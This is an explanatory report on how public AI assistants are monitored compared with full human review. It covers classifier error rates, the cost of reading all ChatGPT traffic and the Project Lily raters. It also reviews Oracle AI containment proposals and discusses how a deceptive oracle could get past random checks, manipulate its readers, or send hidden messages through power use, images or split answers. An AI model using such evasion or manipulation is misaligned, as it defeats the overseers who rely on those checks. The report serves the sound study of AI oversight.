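# Human review of every query versus automated monitoring of public AI systems

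## What reviewing every query means, and what replaces it

In human review of an AI system, people read what users ask and what the system answers, and step in when something is wrong. In automated monitoring, software does most of the reading and passes a small part of the exchanges to people. The companies behind public AI assistants rely mainly on automated monitoring because their users send far more questions than any staff could read. Early proposals for keeping a very capable AI system safe assumed that there would be few questions and that a few trusted people could look at every one.

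### An oracle and a public assistant

Those proposals concerned Oracle AI, an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. It might design a drug, but a chemist would have to read the design and decide to make it. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, list controls that researchers have suggested, including physical containment, yes-or-no answers, and a reset after each question so that the system cannot influence its user over a long series of answers. An oracle's operators are the people who ask it questions and receive its answers. In the 2012 paper that developed the idea, they are a small, trusted team.

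In full human review, a person reads every exchange (a query and its answer) before or soon after someone uses the answer. If five operators each ask twenty questions a day, they produce a hundred exchanges. Five people can read that many, argue over the doubtful ones and leave an answer unused until the next morning.

An oracle's operators both ask the questions and guard against dangerous answers. A public assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT handles more questions, and they come from strangers, who may themselves be the source of the danger. The guards are company staff who took no part in the conversation. The unit of review also changes, because many assistants now work as agents, carrying out long tasks by running programs and using websites. One request may set off hundreds of steps, and a harmful project may consist of many requests that each look ordinary. A deployed system's traffic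 is all the exchanges it handles in a given period, such as everything ChatGPT's users asked last Tuesday and the answers they got.

### What a person who reads everything provides

Full human review does at least five things. This report uses its own list of them to compare the cases; the companies and researchers named here do not use it.

- Coverage: nothing goes unread. If one user in a million asks for help with a poisoning, somebody sees that exchange.
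- Timing: a person can stop an answer before anyone uses it.
- Context: the reader knows who is asking and what they asked before. A question about the lethal dose of a sedative means one thing from a ward nurse and another from someone who has spent an hour writing about a hated relative.
- Noticing problems nobody had listed: a reader on the lookout for weapons questions can still stop at an answer that flatters a user into a ruinous investment.
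- Accountable judgement: a named person decides, has the power to act on the decision, and can later explain it.

A system can easily provide some of these functions without the others. A team that reads yesterday's exchanges every morning has coverage, but it reads them too late to block any answers. A filter that blocks an answer in half a second has timing, but no particular person has made a judgement. Full human review makes all five functions possible, though a given team may not perform them well. People tire and skim, and an operator who cannot check an answer learns little from reading it. Sarma and Hay mention answers that are hard to verify as one way for an oracle to pursue plans unknown to its user.

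### The usual automated arrangement

OpenAI, Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), Microsoft and Google have published accounts of how they monitor their services. These accounts describe steps and tools but mostly omit how often the tools err. The steps are similar across companies.

The first is screening while the system produces its answer. The main tool is the classifier, a model that sorts exchanges into fixed categories such as harmful or harmless. One classifier might score how likely each prompt is to ask for malware. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once during the conversation, each for one type of harm. When a classifier flags an exchange, the system can add instructions that steer Claude away from the harmful content, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the answer. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's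 models through its Azure cloud service, also filters prompts and answers during generation. This screening runs without human involvement and has to be fast and inexpensive to run.

The next step is flagging. A flag is an automated signal that an exchange or account may need action or human review. For example, four requests for a fake bank login page within an hour might raise one. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists tools including classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. Microsoft also scores patterns of use. A customer's score rises with the frequency and severity of harmful content and with signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts (efforts to get a model to ignore its rules). Users can also report content, so companies don't have to rely only on automated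 detection.

The companies then sort the flags in different ways. Microsoft uses an AI model by default, and employees look at a case when the automated review's confidence is too low or the review is unavailable. OpenAI says trained staff assess a flagged conversation together with the surrounding exchanges and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems may pick up a signal of concern without fully capturing intent.

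The model in Microsoft's arrangement is an AI monitor, a general language model instructed to read transcripts and report problems. A company might tell one to read a day of coding sessions and describe anything the account's owner would object to. Unlike a classifier, an AI monitor can in principle report problems that fit no predefined category.

Human reviewers mostly see what software has already picked out. OpenAI states that, in its work against child sexual exploitation, internal expert review happens only when a classifier flags possible abuse. Even a skilled reviewer cannot catch an exchange that the software fails to flag, unless a user's report or a later search turns it up.

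Escalation means passing a flagged case to a person, or from one reviewer to someone more senior or specialised. A first reviewer who cannot tell whether a message is a threat or part of a short story might pass the case to an investigator trained in violent behaviour. OpenAI investigates only a limited subset of cases in depth, which staff assess against structured criteria, and it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others.

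Most cases end with a warning or with the account being restricted, suspended or banned. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Roughly one appeal in ten succeeded, but that rate is a poor guide to how many bans were mistakes, because few banned users appealed and those who did are unlikely to be typical.

The last step is to analyse stored traffic hours or weeks later. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that offline classifiers can outperform real-time ones because nobody is waiting for an answer, so the company can use more computing power on each exchange. Companies can also analyse stored exchanges together. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account, which can expose an influence operation whose individual posts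 look harmless.

Automated monitoring can only find patterns across exchanges if those exchanges are stored. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company stores prompts and answers for 55 days on the Gemini API, the service through which developers use its models. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the most sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts, so the company introduced 30-day storage with its Claude Fable 5 model. Banks, hospitals and law firms found that hard to accept. Anthropic responded with a scheme in which customers can hold the stored data and receive the flags, which their own staff then handle. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar scheme, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's exchanges, and OpenAI's employees learn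 the type of activity but cannot read the text.

These schemes keep a good deal of coverage but move human judgement outside the company or remove it. Microsoft lets some customers opt out of human review but warns that this may make detection less accurate.

Vetted access is a further measure that works before any traffic exists. The provider gives a model or capability only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. A vaccine laboratory, for example, might get answers that the public version blocks about a pathogen. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report describes manual vetting of an organisation's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security. Vetting restores some of the context that operators of an oracle had from the start.

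### Counting the errors

Four measures describe how well a reader or monitor finds what it is meant to find. On a hypothetical day with one million exchanges, users seek help with a serious crime in 100 of them, and a classifier catches 90 of those.

| Term | Meaning | On the invented day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | Share of all exchanges that are truly of the kind sought | 100 of 1,000,000, or 0.01% |
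| Miss rate | Share of truly harmful exchanges that the monitor fails to flag | 10 of 100, or 10% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless exchanges that the monitor wrongly flags | 9,999 of 999,900, or 1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged exchanges that are truly harmful | 90 of 10,089, or about 0.9% |

A classifier that is wrong about only one harmless exchange in a hundred sounds good. Yet its reviewers would open about 112 flagged exchanges for each real case. The reason is the base rate. With *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false positive rate,

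precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

When *b* is tiny, precision depends mostly on *f*. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges instead of 90 would raise precision only to about 1%, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise it to about 47%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is also the limiting factor for software that searches computer systems for break-ins. The five operators with their hundred exchanges do not face this problem because they read everything and need no flags.

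Designers can usually catch more harmful exchanges by setting the classifier to flag at a lower score, but it will also raise more false alarms. The right score depends partly on how much work the reviewers can take on.

Miss rates are also much harder to learn than precision. Reviewers learn a classifier's precision by working through its flags, but to find its misses, somebody has to look at traffic that raised no flag or plant test cases. The standard method is to inspect a random sample of the traffic and estimate the rest from it. If reviewers read 500 random exchanges and find 25 with bad medical advice, about 5% of all traffic probably has the same fault. Sampling works badly for rare harms. On the invented day, a random sample of 10,000 exchanges would contain one of the 100 harmful ones on average, and would have about a 37% chance of containing none. Microsoft also says it reviews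 a sample of a customer's prompts, but it draws that sample after its system has detected signs of abuse, so it learns little about the traffic that looked clean.

### Misuse by the asker and misbehaviour by the system

So far "harmful" has covered both misuse by the asker, such as a request for working malware, and misbehaviour by the system. Misbehaviour includes an answer that deceives its reader or, in an example OpenAI gives, an agent that continues to act after its user has told it to stop. The oracle literature is mainly about misbehaviour, especially by a system that manipulates the person questioning it. The arrangement described above is better suited to misuse, because its usual last resort is to ban the user. When the model is at fault, the remedy is to restrict, retrain or withdraw it. Anthropic and OpenAI now both cite the two problems together when they explain why they want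 to monitor across many exchanges.

Evidence of misuse is often in the query or the account's history, while evidence of misbehaviour by the model tends to be in its answer or action, and sometimes only someone who knows the right answer can spot it. A classifier for weapons questions won't flag a polite but subtly false reply about tax. Account histories may not help either, since a fault in the model can appear just once per person across thousands of unrelated users.

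Full human review is a weaker defence against a deceptive AI system than against a malicious user, because reading a request for a poison is safe, but reading a manipulative answer exposes the reviewer to manipulation. AI monitors may have a related weakness. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, which is convenient for spotting spam or malware requests, but a monitor that shares its origins with the system it checks could share that system's faults.

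Conversely, a monitor that compares an agent's actions with its user's instructions may be good at catching an agent that oversteps them, but it would not flag a swindler whose agent followed instructions exactly.

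## The 2012 oracle proposal and its small team of operators

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom published *Thinking Inside the Box* in 2012, when all three worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. They asked whether people could safely use an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, if it were far more intelligent than they were. Nobody could be certain of such a system's goals, so its operators had to be prepared for hostility. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI system that was free to act, but would still be dangerous.

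### The rules for operators

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper that summarises the methods, describes a machine inside a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), perhaps surrounded by explosives and buried in a concrete bunker. It favours crude physical barriers because a superintelligent system might hack an advanced lock but couldn't break through a wall without limbs. These barriers can't stop an oracle from persuading someone to let it out, so containment also depends a good deal on the people who question it.

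Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom want the operators to ask narrow questions. They advise against long, undirected conversations, which would give the oracle more opportunity to manipulate the person typing. The operators should also restrict the form of the answers. An oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" needs far more exchanges to build a persuasive case than one that writes essays. Accepting a probability to three significant figures, the companion paper's example, loosens this restriction from three possible replies to roughly a thousand, although the operators may then need fewer follow-up questions.

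Independent experts should search the answers for hidden messages, such as instructions to an outsider encoded in the design of a molecule. Between questions, the operators reset the system to an earlier state so that it has no memory of earlier questions, which rules out some long-term plans.

None of these rules requires the operators to log and read every exchange. Such a rule seemed unnecessary because people who put a question to an oracle do so to read the answer. The rules also assume that there are few enough answers for experts to study, and that the operators are loyal and want the answers for good ends. The companion paper acknowledges that owners could use an oracle selfishly or destructively, but its controls restrict only the machine. Full human review happens only because the operators would ask the questions themselves, and it would disappear once strangers asked the questions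 and took the answers away.

### Checking answers at random

An operator can read the formula of a proposed cancer drug in a minute, but finding out whether the drug works takes years. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom address this problem with test questions. The operators ask only what they could in principle verify, and they must be ready to check any answer. They then thoroughly check some answers chosen at random. If one is false, they reject everything the oracle has told them.

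According to the companion paper, the operators should choose which answers to check only after the oracle has answered. An oracle that recognised special test questions could answer those correctly and give false answers to the rest. The paper suggests checking a thousand answers, which would give a pretty good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness however many questions the operators had asked.

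A short calculation shows how good that estimate is. Suppose a share *p* of the oracle's answers is false. One randomly chosen answer is true with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* random checks all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The operators want the largest *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean result:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* checks that find no errors, the operators can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. For 1,000 checks the limit is 0.3%, so if the oracle has answered 10,000 questions, up to about 30 of its answers could still be false. The formula does not include the total number of answers, so 1,000 checks give about the same limit on the error rate for a million answers as for 10,000.

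For a system that might be waiting for one good opportunity, 0.3% is not very reassuring. If 10,000 answers include a single false one, a thousand random checks have a 90% chance of missing it. If they include 30 false ones, the chance of missing them all falls to about 4%. The method is therefore much better at catching a plan that requires many false answers than a plan that requires one. Restricting the oracle to "yes" and "no" helps because it is hard to do much damage with one false "yes". The companion paper also raises the possibility of deterrence, since a system that risks detection has a reason to behave.

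The 3/*n* limit holds only if operators choose the answers to check at random. If they check the ones that look odd or are easy to check, they learn little about the rest. The limit also applies only to the pool they sampled, and next year's questions may be of a different kind.

The checkers must also be able to recognise errors. If they spot only half of the false answers they examine, the limit doubles to 6/*n*, or 0.6% for a thousand checks. If they never spot a certain type of error, clean checks provide no evidence about how common it is. This is a reason to prefer questions in fields where checking is reliable. Sarma and Hay concentrate on oracles that do only mathematics, where a simple program can verify a fully formal proof line by line.

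Finally, the oracle must be unable to tell which answers the operators will check. It might guess from how expensive an answer is to check. Operators can test a predicted chemical reaction in an afternoon, but they would hesitate to build a power station just to test its design. An oracle that gave false answers only when checks were expensive would pass every check, unless the operators were willing to pay for any of them. The checks could also take a long time. If each took a team a week, a thousand would take about 19 years.

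Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tries to make false answers less harmful instead. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) proposes asking only "safe questions", which a person could answer without the AI system's help. His example is a scientist with two equally promising cancer cures, each of which would take three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the oracle which to try first. A false answer would delay the cure by three years, which is no worse than an unlucky guess, and the reply is a single bit, too small to hide much of a message. Experts could review each question before anyone asked the oracle. Under this restriction, the oracle can only speed up work that people could have done anyway.

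### Reading as a danger

Checking whether an answer is true does not catch one that is accurate but chosen for its effect on the reader. The companion paper calls social engineering, or manipulating people to get round a security system, an oracle's most dangerous tool. The oracle could offer its operators a world without hunger or disease, find each person's weaknesses, or exploit rivalries within the team. It might hand over a brilliant technology with an undetectable flaw. It might also become so important to the economy that nobody dared to turn it off, whatever it did.

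Most of the evidence on whether a reader would give in comes from a role-playing game. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky devised it to support his claim that a superhuman intelligence could take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who decides whether to release it. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a player's account, gives the usual rules. The players exchange text for two hours, and the gatekeeper wins by not releasing the AI in that time. The AI player may not use real bribes or threats, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper chooses it knowingly and voluntarily.

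Yudkowsky played the AI five times and persuaded three gatekeepers to let him out, although they would have received $10 for refusing. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, the pseudonymous player Tuxedage later reported playing one game as gatekeeper and one as the AI, and claimed to have won both.

These games show that some people will give way to argument alone, even when the arguer is only human, but not how often this would happen. Three successes in five attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. Even that range assumes the gatekeepers were a random sample of people, but they were volunteers. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts private, so nobody else can examine what persuaded the gatekeepers. Yampolskiy dismissed the experiments as unscientific and designed to show that confinement is impossible.

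The rules also differ from the 2012 proposal, making the gatekeeper's task harder than a real operator's in some ways and easier in others. A gatekeeper has to keep talking for the full two hours, which is the sort of open-ended conversation that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom tell operators to avoid. A real operator could walk away or ask a colleague. But a real oracle could make real offers, and it could trick someone into releasing it by accident, which the game excludes. The games are better evidence for keeping conversations short than for abandoning oracles.

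### Guards, logs and drills

More gatekeepers might make manipulation harder. People who discuss the game have suggested using several who must all agree to a release, including one who only reads transcripts and whom the AI doesn't know about. An argument tailored to one person's weaknesses would then also have to work on a stranger.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) treat the problem as one of computer security. They see a small team as an advantage because its members can be carefully screened and trained by the system's developers, whereas ordinary security training has to reach people throughout a large company. But those few people could face "extremely clever trickery". They also worry about outside spies and about an employee who releases the system out of conviction.

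Their suggestions include redundant real-time supervision by people or systems outside the container, tested with varied drills. A drill might plant a suspicious answer and record whether the supervisors react, which would measure their miss rate. The authors also discuss tripwires, which shut the system down when they detect an anomaly such as the system modifying its own code. Developers might ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to raise false alarms, "to disastrous effect". False alarms are therefore a problem even in a laboratory with a single AI system.

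Logs are needed for oversight, but reading them may carry risks. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), an earlier and shorter paper by the same three authors, calls for protecting the integrity of log files, since a system that could alter its own record could hide what it had done. It also rules out two-way conversation with systems above a certain level of intelligence and urges great care even in reading their logs. In the 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues add that an alarm may have to censor the details of what set it off, because those details could carry a manipulative message. They mention speculation about log entries that could "hack the brains" of readers, though they regard such attacks as less pressing than ordinary software vulnerabilities.

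A system could also send messages by routes that nobody thinks to check, such as by varying its computation to draw a pattern in a graph of its power use, or by hiding text inside an image. An untrained person who received such a message might not realise that plugging in a cable mattered. The experts who search answers for hidden messages would not see any of this unless they also watched the power meter. One countermeasure is to add random noise to outputs, which can destroy a hidden message without anyone finding it.

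Yampolskiy came to doubt that any such arrangement would keep an AI contained. He had presented his 2011 protocol as a way to delay harm, and in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) he concluded that powerful AI systems are uncontainable. He cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. He notes that the proof concerns arbitrary programs. It leaves open whether people could reliably judge one particular oracle.

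### Removing the reason to manipulate

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, accept the pessimistic view of human readers. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and will do whatever earns it the most reward, and that at least one possible answer would lead to its release. Their two designs are meant to be safe even if the person reading the answer has no resistance to it.

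In the counterfactual oracle, the system earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Each time it answers, there is a small probability of an "erasure", in which the answer goes to an automated judge instead of the operators. The judge waits to see what actually happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives no reward and shuts down before the operators read its answer. Manipulating the operators cannot increase the oracle's reward, because they read the answer only when no reward is at stake.

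Let *F* be the quantity that the operators ask about, such as a share price in three months, and *o* the oracle's answer. The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports the true expected value. Minus the squared error, −(*F* − *o*)², is one example. Since only erasures count, the oracle does best by reporting the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody has seen its answer.

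Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. With no published prediction, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If a prediction was published, the company instead earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the oracle published a prediction of 6. The network learned only from cases where its prediction was erased instead of published. Its error in those cases fell to zero, but its published predictions stayed wrong because publishing them changed the profits.

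In the same example, an ordinary oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do best to predict 10.5. The company's profit would then be 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, so the prediction would pass any random check for truth, even though it had caused the whole increase from 6. The counterfactual design prevents this because its oracle predicts 6, although it looks less accurate as a result.

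Operators who want a warning need to know what would happen without it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can prevent from coming true. It proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's version works only for questions that an automated judge can settle. If the operators ask whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even when an erasure has hidden the oracle's answer. The judge must be safe from manipulation. After an erasure, the operators must also not ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might predict that they would read the second one's answer, and then its own answer would no longer describe a world without an oracle's influence.

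The low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that the operators believe to be safe, which in the extreme case is just "yes" and "no". Because people read these answers, a prediction can still influence its own outcome. If the oracle names the share that will rise most this week, investors may buy it and make the answer true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

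The list can also include answers that are not easy to check. Operators could ask which of several research projects to fund, then fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective. This brings back a human evaluator, but the evaluator judges the results of an answer that could not contain much persuasion.

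The reward has to depend on one answer at a time. Otherwise an oracle might give a series of harmless answers that together amount to a dangerous message. Using several oracles can create the same problem. Suppose messages of up to 5 bits are safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. The operators could ask two oracles for 5 bits each. This is safe if they can verify and reward the first half before requesting the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a message that neither could have sent alone. The companion paper is more hopeful about using several oracles as a check. It suggests asking the same question of slightly different oracles that can't communicate, since a lie would succeed only if all of them chose the same one.

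Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs depend on the oracle pursuing the reward its builders defined. If training produced a system with some other aim, occasionally hiding its answers would not make the rest safe. The experiment with 26 companies shows that the scoring works in a small network that cannot manipulate anyone, but it is not evidence about a system that can. The designs also do little to prevent misuse, because an accurate, honest answer can still help an operator with bad intentions.

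### Other people's oracles

A careful team does not stop anyone else from building an oracle or a system that acts by itself. Babcock and colleagues expect strict containment, such as a few shuffled yes-or-no answers, to be unworkable for developers in a race, because whoever adopted it would fall behind. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai box experiment are people still interested* calls this the real problem with confinement, because whoever confines an AI system less is likely to have the more effective one, and sooner or later someone will loosen the restrictions too far.

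The companion paper replies that the world is unlikely to give up AI research, so steering developers towards oracles is worthwhile. It argues that developers could agree on an oracle more easily than on an autonomous system. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI system to have their own values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately.

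Agreeing on a definition would not remove the commercial incentive to relax it. A team that waits for its random checks gets less done than a rival whose system writes long answers and runs its own programs, and public assistants have come to resemble the rival's system. Even a perfectly contained oracle might give its owners only a head start, which they would have to use before someone else released a system built with less care.

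### The five functions in the oracle design

Between them, the operators see every answer, but they verify only a sample, and the 3/*n* limit restricts what they can conclude from it. For harms much rarer than one in a thousand, as in the traffic of a public assistant, they would need many more clean checks.

The design's clearest strength is that nothing happens until a person acts on an answer, so the operators can wait for the checks to finish. If they act sooner, rejecting all the answers after a failed check may come too late. But operators who have read a manipulative answer cannot undo its effect on them, and holding back a drug design does not protect the person who has to evaluate it.

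The operators ask every question themselves, so they know who asked it and why, but they do not know the oracle's aims. Resets make these aims harder to study by preventing any behaviour that would develop over a long series of exchanges.

A human reader might notice a problem that nobody had listed, and including independent experts makes this more likely. But if the system is more intelligent than its readers, they are least likely to notice the most serious problems. Yes-or-no answers limit how much the oracle can hide, but they also give readers little to examine.

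A few named people exercise judgement and are accountable for it. They can refuse to use an answer or shut the machine down. Armstrong and O'Rourke have an automated judge reward their counterfactual oracle for accuracy, because they do not trust a human reader to withstand the answers. The operators still decide what to ask and what to do with the reply, and the design does not provide for anyone to review their decisions.

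## What reading all ChatGPT traffic would take, and what human readers do now

The operators of an oracle AI read every answer because they asked the question themselves. ChatGPT takes questions from the public, but OpenAI could in principle hire people to read them all, and published figures give a rough idea of the cost.

### How many messages there are

In mid-2025 OpenAI told the news site Axios that ChatGPT was handling more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, up from 1 billion the previous December, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek news item based on CNBC's reporting, gives a higher count from August 2025 of more than 3 billion messages a day, when the service had about 700 million weekly users. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a vendor's page, still lists 2.5 billion as the latest official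 figure. The estimates below use 3 billion. At 2.5 billion, the hours and costs of reading everything would be a sixth lower.

Both counts are more than a year old, and ChatGPT has grown since. It had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by late 2026, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн*, a Russian-language report that cites Bloomberg. If the average weekly user still sends about 30 messages a week, as in August 2025, ChatGPT now receives about 5 billion messages a day. That average may have risen or fallen. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, but an influx of new users who send few messages would lower the average.

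ChatGPT is only part of OpenAI's traffic. Other companies' programs reach the same models through OpenAI's API, which OpenAI says processed more than 15 billion tokens a minute in early 2026. A token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of a word in English.

### The cost of reading all of it

Suppose a reader spends 30 seconds on each exchange. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute that is enough for 120 words, so the reader would have to skim most long answers. The total is

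3 billion × 30 seconds = 90 billion seconds, or 25 million hours a day.

If each person reads for six hours a day, OpenAI would need about 4.2 million readers on duty every day. At $50 an hour, roughly what it reportedly pays contractors who read chats now, they would cost $1.25 billion a day, or about $456 billion a year. For 5 billion messages a day, the daily cost would be about $2.1 billion.

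OpenAI could not afford this. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the company projected $25 billion in revenue for 2026. Reading everything would cost 18 times that. The projection is unconfirmed, but even if the true figure were three times as high, the cost would still be six times OpenAI's revenue. Reading would cost about 42 cents per exchange, or $54 a month for the average weekly user of August 2025. Even readers paid $5 an hour would cost about $46 billion a year, more than the projected revenue.

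Those sums cover reading every message, but not reading it before the user sees the answer. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* converts the lower count into 29,000 messages a second, and 3 billion a day is about 35,000. Approving each answer before it was shown would take about a million people reading at any given moment, and more at busy times. Every user would wait at least half a minute for a reply.

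Reading the API traffic would be harder still. The API processes 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 16 trillion words a day, which would take almost 190 million people to read. That overstates the work, because programs often resend the same text with each request, but reading even a hundredth of it would take nearly two million people.

### What a sample of the traffic can show

OpenAI could easily afford 500 readers. The table compares them with a staff large enough to read everything, at the same speed and pay.

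| | Reading everything | 500 readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchanges read per day | 3 billion | 360,000 |
| Share of traffic | All | About 1 in 8,300 |
| Cost per year | $456 billion | $55 million |

The 500 readers could measure the rate of common faults nearly as well as the 4.2 million. If 1% of answers flatter the user, a random sample of 360,000 answers would contain about 3,600 flattering ones, enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.03 percentage points. OpenAI could use such samples to tell whether this week's model flatters people more than last week's.

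Random checks are much less useful for ruling out rare faults. By the 3/*n* rule from the oracle case, a thousand random checks without an error show that the error rate is probably below 0.3%. On ChatGPT's traffic, 0.3% is 9 million bad answers a day. If the 500 readers found nothing wrong in a whole day's 360,000 exchanges, there could still be up to 25,000 bad answers a day. To show that the rate is below one in a billion, they would need about three billion clean checks, equal to a full day of traffic. This would take them 23 years, and OpenAI would have replaced the model many times before they finished.

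Reading a sample also does little for the particular person who needs help. If one exchange in a million were a request for help with a poisoning, there would be 3,000 such requests a day, and the readers would see about one every three days. If someone spread a harmful project over 100 messages, there would be about a 1% chance that the readers would see any of them.

OpenAI already uses samples to study its traffic. For its adoption figures, it took 0.1% of users who had joined between October 2025 and May 2026, and an automated classifier sorted their messages into 53 categories of use. The analysis left out banned users and anyone under 18. That is reasonable for a study of adoption, but a safety team would particularly want to include both groups.

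### Project Lily

People do read ChatGPT conversations, mostly for reasons that have little to do with catching dangerous ones. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked documents and real prompts, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' chats and rate the replies. The contractors may see whole conversations. The aim is to improve ChatGPT's answers, and Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review for this purpose.

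According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, a contractor reads an excerpt from a conversation, summarises what the user was trying to do, then criticises several versions of ChatGPT's reply and scores each from one to seven. A "user memories summary" appears above the conversation. It gives an overview of the person's past dealings with ChatGPT and can include personal circumstances and sometimes a location.

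The contractors judge whether a reply answers the question and whether its manner is right. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, they mark down patronising language, surplus emojis, stock AI phrases and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They also mark down claims to human experience, such as a recipe that begins "as a chef, I like to", though ChatGPT may write that it found some information.

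These readers flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise check facts. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team evaluates accuracy. Other staff run the safety checks that look for users who may hurt someone.

A courteous answer that gets a tax rule slightly wrong could score well in Project Lily. A contractor might notice if a user described a plan to hurt someone, but the job is to rate ChatGPT's reply. The hundreds of people on the project therefore cannot be counted as safety reviewers in a comparison with full human review.

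They also take far longer than the 30 seconds used in the calculation above. If reading a conversation, summarising it and scoring several replies took ten minutes, 500 contractors would get through 18,000 conversations a day. One contractor called the work repetitive and said the guidelines kept changing and sometimes contradicted each other. Scores from different versions of the guidelines may not be comparable, which makes them a poor record of whether ChatGPT is improving.

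### What human readers are good for

Project Lily still has people judge the tone of replies, which filters for weapons or malware do not do. A sycophantic answer may contain no forbidden subject, and a user who enjoys being flattered has little reason to report it. People who sued OpenAI allege that the sycophancy of its GPT-4o model contributed to several suicides. If they are right, some of the worst harm came from the tone of replies, which an ordinary reader can judge.

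A reader's judgement can also affect people far outside the conversation being read. An operator who rejects an oracle's answer protects whoever would have used it. A contractor's low score becomes part of the data OpenAI uses to change the model, so it can affect answers to people whose conversations nobody will ever read. This may be the best argument for paying people to read a tiny share of the traffic, but it applies only to faults that recur, because later training doesn't help the person who had the original conversation.

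Human readers could also measure what automated monitoring misses. Project Lily's contractors read ordinary conversations all day, and most of these have presumably raised no flag. OpenAI could ask the contractors to mark any conversation that a safety specialist should see, then check how many of those its software had already flagged. The contractors would need training to do this well. This would also turn a project for improving answers into a search for suspicious users, which asks people to accept a different use of their conversations.

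### The filter between users and readers

Contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI also passes conversations through its Privacy Filter, a small model that removes personal details. OpenAI has publicly released a version of the filter and says it uses a fine-tuned version itself.

The filter labels every token in a passage in a single pass, for example as part of a name, part of a phone number, or nothing private. A second step selects the most plausible sequence of labels, so that a full name counts as one item instead of two unrelated words. Software can then replace each item with a placeholder. The filter covers eight categories: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

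On a standard test set, the released version found about 98% of the personal details, and about 94% of what it marked was personal (about 97% after OpenAI corrected errors in the test set). The chance of a miss grows with the number of details in a conversation. With ten details and an independent 2% chance of missing each, the chance of missing at least one is about 18%. Real misses probably cluster, since a filter that fails to recognise an unusual surname once may fail every time. The test set is also not a sample of ChatGPT conversations, so the filter could do better or worse in Project Lily.

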